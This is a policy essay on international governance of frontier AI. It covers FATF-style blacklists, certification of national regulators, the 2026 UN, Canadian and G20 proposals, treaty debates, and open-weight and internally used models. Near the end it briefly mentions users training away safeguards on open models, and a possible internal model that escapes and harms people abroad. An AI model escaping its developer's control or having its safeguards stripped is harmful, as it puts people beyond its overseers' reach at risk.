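A small group of similar countries can move fast and draw on its institutes' technical staff, but China and poorer countries may resist rules they had no part in writing. Talks between the United States and China would include the two strongest AI industries, but they would probably be private and exclude most other countries. ISO and IEC have broad membership, and 39 countries were full members of their AI committee at the time. But the national standards bodies on that committee tend to lack deep AI expertise, so companies can dominate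 it.

The ratings are the paper's own judgements, and some are now out of date. The International Network that links the AI safety institutes is the closest thing to the like-minded circle, but its small membership has not made it fast. It took 20 months from its launch to publish its guidance on automated evaluations, compared with 18 months for ISO's shortest schedule, though the institutes also did other work in that time.

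The paper also assigns safety thresholds to the like-minded states because they share values. This makes agreement easier but leaves out China, whose models those states would most need to judge. As a way around this, the paper suggests that the institutes draft a standard and later submit it to ISO and IEC. China would then have a vote, though on a text that other countries had largely settled. The paper's proposal to start all three circles at once, on separate subjects, is more promising. The United States and China would work on incident plans while the institutes develop tests.

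### How a blacklist can enforce voluntary rules

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) is the best evidence that governments can enforce standards on each other without a treaty. The G7 set it up in 1989 to fight money laundering. More than 200 countries and territories have committed to follow its 40 recommendations, one of which is that banks must check who their customers are. The United States and China are both members.

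Enforcement begins with peer review. Experts from other countries study a country's laws, then visit for about two weeks to question officials, prosecutors and banks. They grade the laws and, separately, how well the laws work in practice. The members discuss the experts' report and publish it. A country with serious gaps usually gets a year to fix them. If it fails, the FATF puts it on a public "grey list" with a plan of action, and takes it off only after another visit. Pakistan went on the list in 2018 and had to complete 34 items before it came off in October 2022. A few countries, including Iran and North Korea, are on a "black list", and the FATF asks its members to take countermeasures against these two.

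Most of the penalty for being listed comes from banks, which ask more questions about payments to and from the country, charge more, or stop doing business there. *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows* (Kida and Paetzold, 2021), an IMF working paper, estimated that capital inflows fall by 7.6% of GDP on average. The paper used machine learning to control for other causes, but investors may have had reasons to leave a badly run country anyway. *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Fight Terrorist Financing* (Julia Morse, 2019) found that listed countries made terrorist financing a crime sooner than others did.

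Passing a law is easier than changing what firms do. For *Global Shell Games* (2014), Findley, Nielson and Sharman posed as customers and asked thousands of firms around the world to set up companies for them. Nearly half of the replies included no request for proper identification. Firms in tax havens, which had been under pressure for years, followed the rules better than firms in rich countries. In 2016, the FATF's review found the United States non-compliant with the recommendation on who owns companies, but the FATF never put it on the grey list. Peer review can expose a powerful country's failures, but mainly weaker countries suffer the market penalty.

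### Certifying countries instead of companies

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an International AI Organization, partly modeled on the FATF, to certify whether a country's oversight of AI meets minimum international standards. National regulators would normally certify companies, although a country with few experts could ask the organization to monitor its firms directly.

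Participating countries would enforce the system through their own trade laws. They would ban imports of goods whose supply chains use AI from uncertified countries, and could stop selling those countries specialised AI chips. A country might have to adopt these bans to get its own certificate. Governments are normally tempted to leave enforcement to each other, but a country that did so here would risk losing its certificate. Countries could therefore avoid enforcing the rules only by acting together.

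The design also eases the secrecy problem, because American inspectors would inspect American laboratories and Chinese inspectors Chinese ones, while the international organisation checked the regulators. Trager and colleagues still warn that a state might use the monitoring to get hold of a rival's technology. Foreigners would also have to trust each regulator to inspect companies that its own government may want to protect. The Boeing 737 MAX showed that a foreign authority can struggle to tell how much the home regulator has checked.

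A smaller scheme of this kind already works in aviation. Since 1992 the FAA has assessed whether other countries' aviation authorities meet international standards. If an authority fails, airlines from that country cannot add flights to the United States. Mexico failed in May 2021, and none of its airlines, however safe, could open new routes to the United States until September 2023. The standards come from a body founded by treaty, but the United States applies the penalty by itself.

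The threat of losing market access would put less pressure on the leading AI powers. Mexican airlines depended on the United States more than it depended on them, and almost every country needs access to international banking. But a group of countries that shut out American AI would lose many of the best models and any software those models had helped write, so the threat would hardly be credible. China has less to lose from a ban because it has a large home market and the United States already restricts sales of advanced chips to it. It would want those restrictions lifted in return for joining. The United States was tightening its restrictions on Chinese companies even as the two countries' leaders met in Shenzhen.

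Certification would work better against countries that might attract developers with weak rules. A small state that wanted to host a frontier developer would need foreign customers and imported chips, and a few large markets acting together could withhold both. Trager and colleagues suggest starting with a small group of countries and expanding it. The group would have to include the United States or China to control enough of the market, and it would probably need both to constrain either one.

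### Proposals from the autumn of 2026

Leaders and ministers from 20 countries and the president of the European Commission issued a joint appeal, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), during the UN General Assembly in September. They ask for mandatory testing and independent evaluation before deployment, common standards, and shared reports of serious incidents. They also want UN members to explore an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed".

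This goes further than the Paris Declaration, which contains no shared thresholds, but it leaves open who would define the capabilities and what the assembled states could then do. The countries with the most to contribute had also not signed. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India as absent as of 22 September. The United States was rejecting any push to regulate AI at the time, according to *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI* (The Canadian Press, 2026). Five of the ten members of the institutes' network were among the original signatories.

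Canada wants a "technology stability board". Its AI minister, Evan Solomon, discussed the idea with G7 colleagues in September and described a body that would evaluate AI models before release (The Canadian Press, *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization*, 2026). Prime Minister Mark Carney suggested modelling it on the Financial Stability Board, which he once chaired. That board coordinates the work of financial authorities from 24 countries and jurisdictions (FSB, 2026). It has no treaty, and its members include both the United States and China.

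The comparison is weaker for testing. The FSB reviews how its members regulate banks, but does not examine a bank's new product before launch. A board that tested models would need its own laboratory or have to rely on the national institutes, and would have to persuade developers to hand over unreleased models. A board closer to the FSB would review how well national institutes did the testing, which would be cheaper and easier for rivals to accept. Solomon was still pressing for the board in December, when *AI minister says need for global tech stability board is urgent* (Karadeglija, 2026) reported his view that countries needed to set something up very quickly.

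Britain takes over the G20 presidency in 2027 and hopes to agree a "Manchester Compact". *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) lists the compact's aims: people should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in, developers should disclose risks and report incidents quickly, independent experts should check how developers manage risks, and AI should stay out of the hands of bad actors. The British AI Security Institute will publish proposals for international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami, and Britain has offered the institute's expertise to other countries.

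The G20 includes the United States, China and India, so an agreement there would cover the countries missing from the September appeal. But the G20 works by consensus, so each of them could weaken the text. Britain is seeking international agreement before it introduces its own AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026), so it does not yet have binding domestic rules that it could ask others to match.

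American politics may make agreement easier. The EU has renewed its push for a global pact since the Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November, according to Uuk's summary of a Financial Times report. But Trump remains president, and Congress can do little to make him negotiate.

### Would only a binding treaty do?

Supporters of a treaty argue that voluntary arrangements fail when they matter most. A company or country that believes it is about to gain a decisive lead has the strongest reason to break a promise, and others may then feel they have to follow. Peer review and blacklists also take years, while a single disaster could be irreversible. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute welcomed the appeals at the UN but argued that the urgency called for practical solutions (Aguirre (2026), in *Statement*). Some campaigners want to go further and impose a global moratorium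 (Business and Human Rights Centre, *60+ civil society organisations and experts call for a global moratorium*).

Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian non-profit, have drafted such a treaty. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher et al., 2025) would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, a tenth of the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk. It would require countries to register all but small clusters of AI chips and let inspectors monitor them. Such inspections need a legal basis, and few governments would open their data centres to a rival because of a voluntary pledge.

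Critics of the treaty approach point out that a binding treaty does not guarantee compliance either. The Soviet Union joined the Biological Weapons Convention, which had no inspectors, in the 1970s and secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles did provide for inspectors, and the two superpowers destroyed 2,692 missiles under it. The United States later accused Russia of cheating and withdrew in 2019. Verification therefore seems to matter more than legal form, though even good verification does not bind a country for ever.

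Another objection to a treaty is that it could take too long. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which provides for inspections, took over a decade to negotiate and another four years to enter into force. If an AI treaty took that long, the models it was designed for would be obsolete at the current pace of development. Governments can move faster. They agreed the Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting chemicals in 1987, two years after a framework convention, and it restricted trade in those chemicals with countries that didn't join. But industry could already foresee substitutes for many of the chemicals, whereas there is no substitute for a frontier model.

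The two sides are partly arguing about different tasks. Countries can share test methods and warnings without a treaty because each gains from them immediately. A promise to stop training is different, since a country that keeps it gives up progress and may lose the race to one that breaks it. The case for a treaty is strong if such limits are necessary, and much weaker if better testing and safeguards would be enough. Even with a treaty, countries would need inspectors who know how to examine a frontier model, and joint testing is one way to train them.

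### Models that never cross a border as products

Most controls on market access are ineffective against openly released weights. An importing country can forbid companies to sell or host a model, but people can still download it and run it on their own machines. Users can also train away the safeguards, so a regulator can learn little about the copies from a certificate that the original model refuses dangerous requests.

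Testing an open-weight model is most useful before release, with the safeguards removed. OpenAI did something like this before publishing its gpt-oss models in August 2025. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace et al., 2025) describes how OpenAI trained a model to be as capable as possible at biology and hacking. The model performed worse than OpenAI's closed o3 model, and only slightly better at biology than existing open models. These comparisons partly justified the release, but they also show how one country's decisions can affect another's. If a Chinese laboratory publishes a stronger open model, an American one can argue that its own release adds little risk, and vice versa.

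Governments have some influence over open models because they can regulate cloud providers and model-sharing platforms. Such rules would reach many ordinary users, since companies and public bodies want support, fast servers and legal certainty. They would not reach a determined group with its own computers, so for the worst risks each country depends on the decision of the country where the developer releases the model, whether or not it recognises that decision.

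Purely internal use is harder to see. A developer can sell an approved model abroad while its staff use a more capable one to write code and run experiments. *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the British institute told the prime minister in November that companies already use AI to develop new models, and that there are "no known methods" to ensure that a model consistently acts as its developers intend. If such a model escaped or were stolen, it could harm people in other countries before the developer had offered it for sale.

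In principle, the import ban proposed by Trager and colleagues would cover some internal use of uncertified models, because a new model built with the help of one would have it in its supply chain. But a customs officer cannot tell which model helped to design a product, so enforcement would depend on the developer's records. The ban would not cover models that the state builds for its armed forces or intelligence services, because the proposal applies only to civilian AI.

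Two other measures could cover models that developers use only internally. Governments of large markets could admit a company's products only if the company let evaluators examine every model it trains, including those it never sells. This would work with developers that need foreign revenue, but not with a state laboratory that sells nothing. Chip suppliers could also require buyers to register large clusters and report what they use them for. Trager and colleagues recommend exploring a registry of specialised hardware, which would show where frontier models could be trained, but inspectors would still have to find out how the chips were being used.
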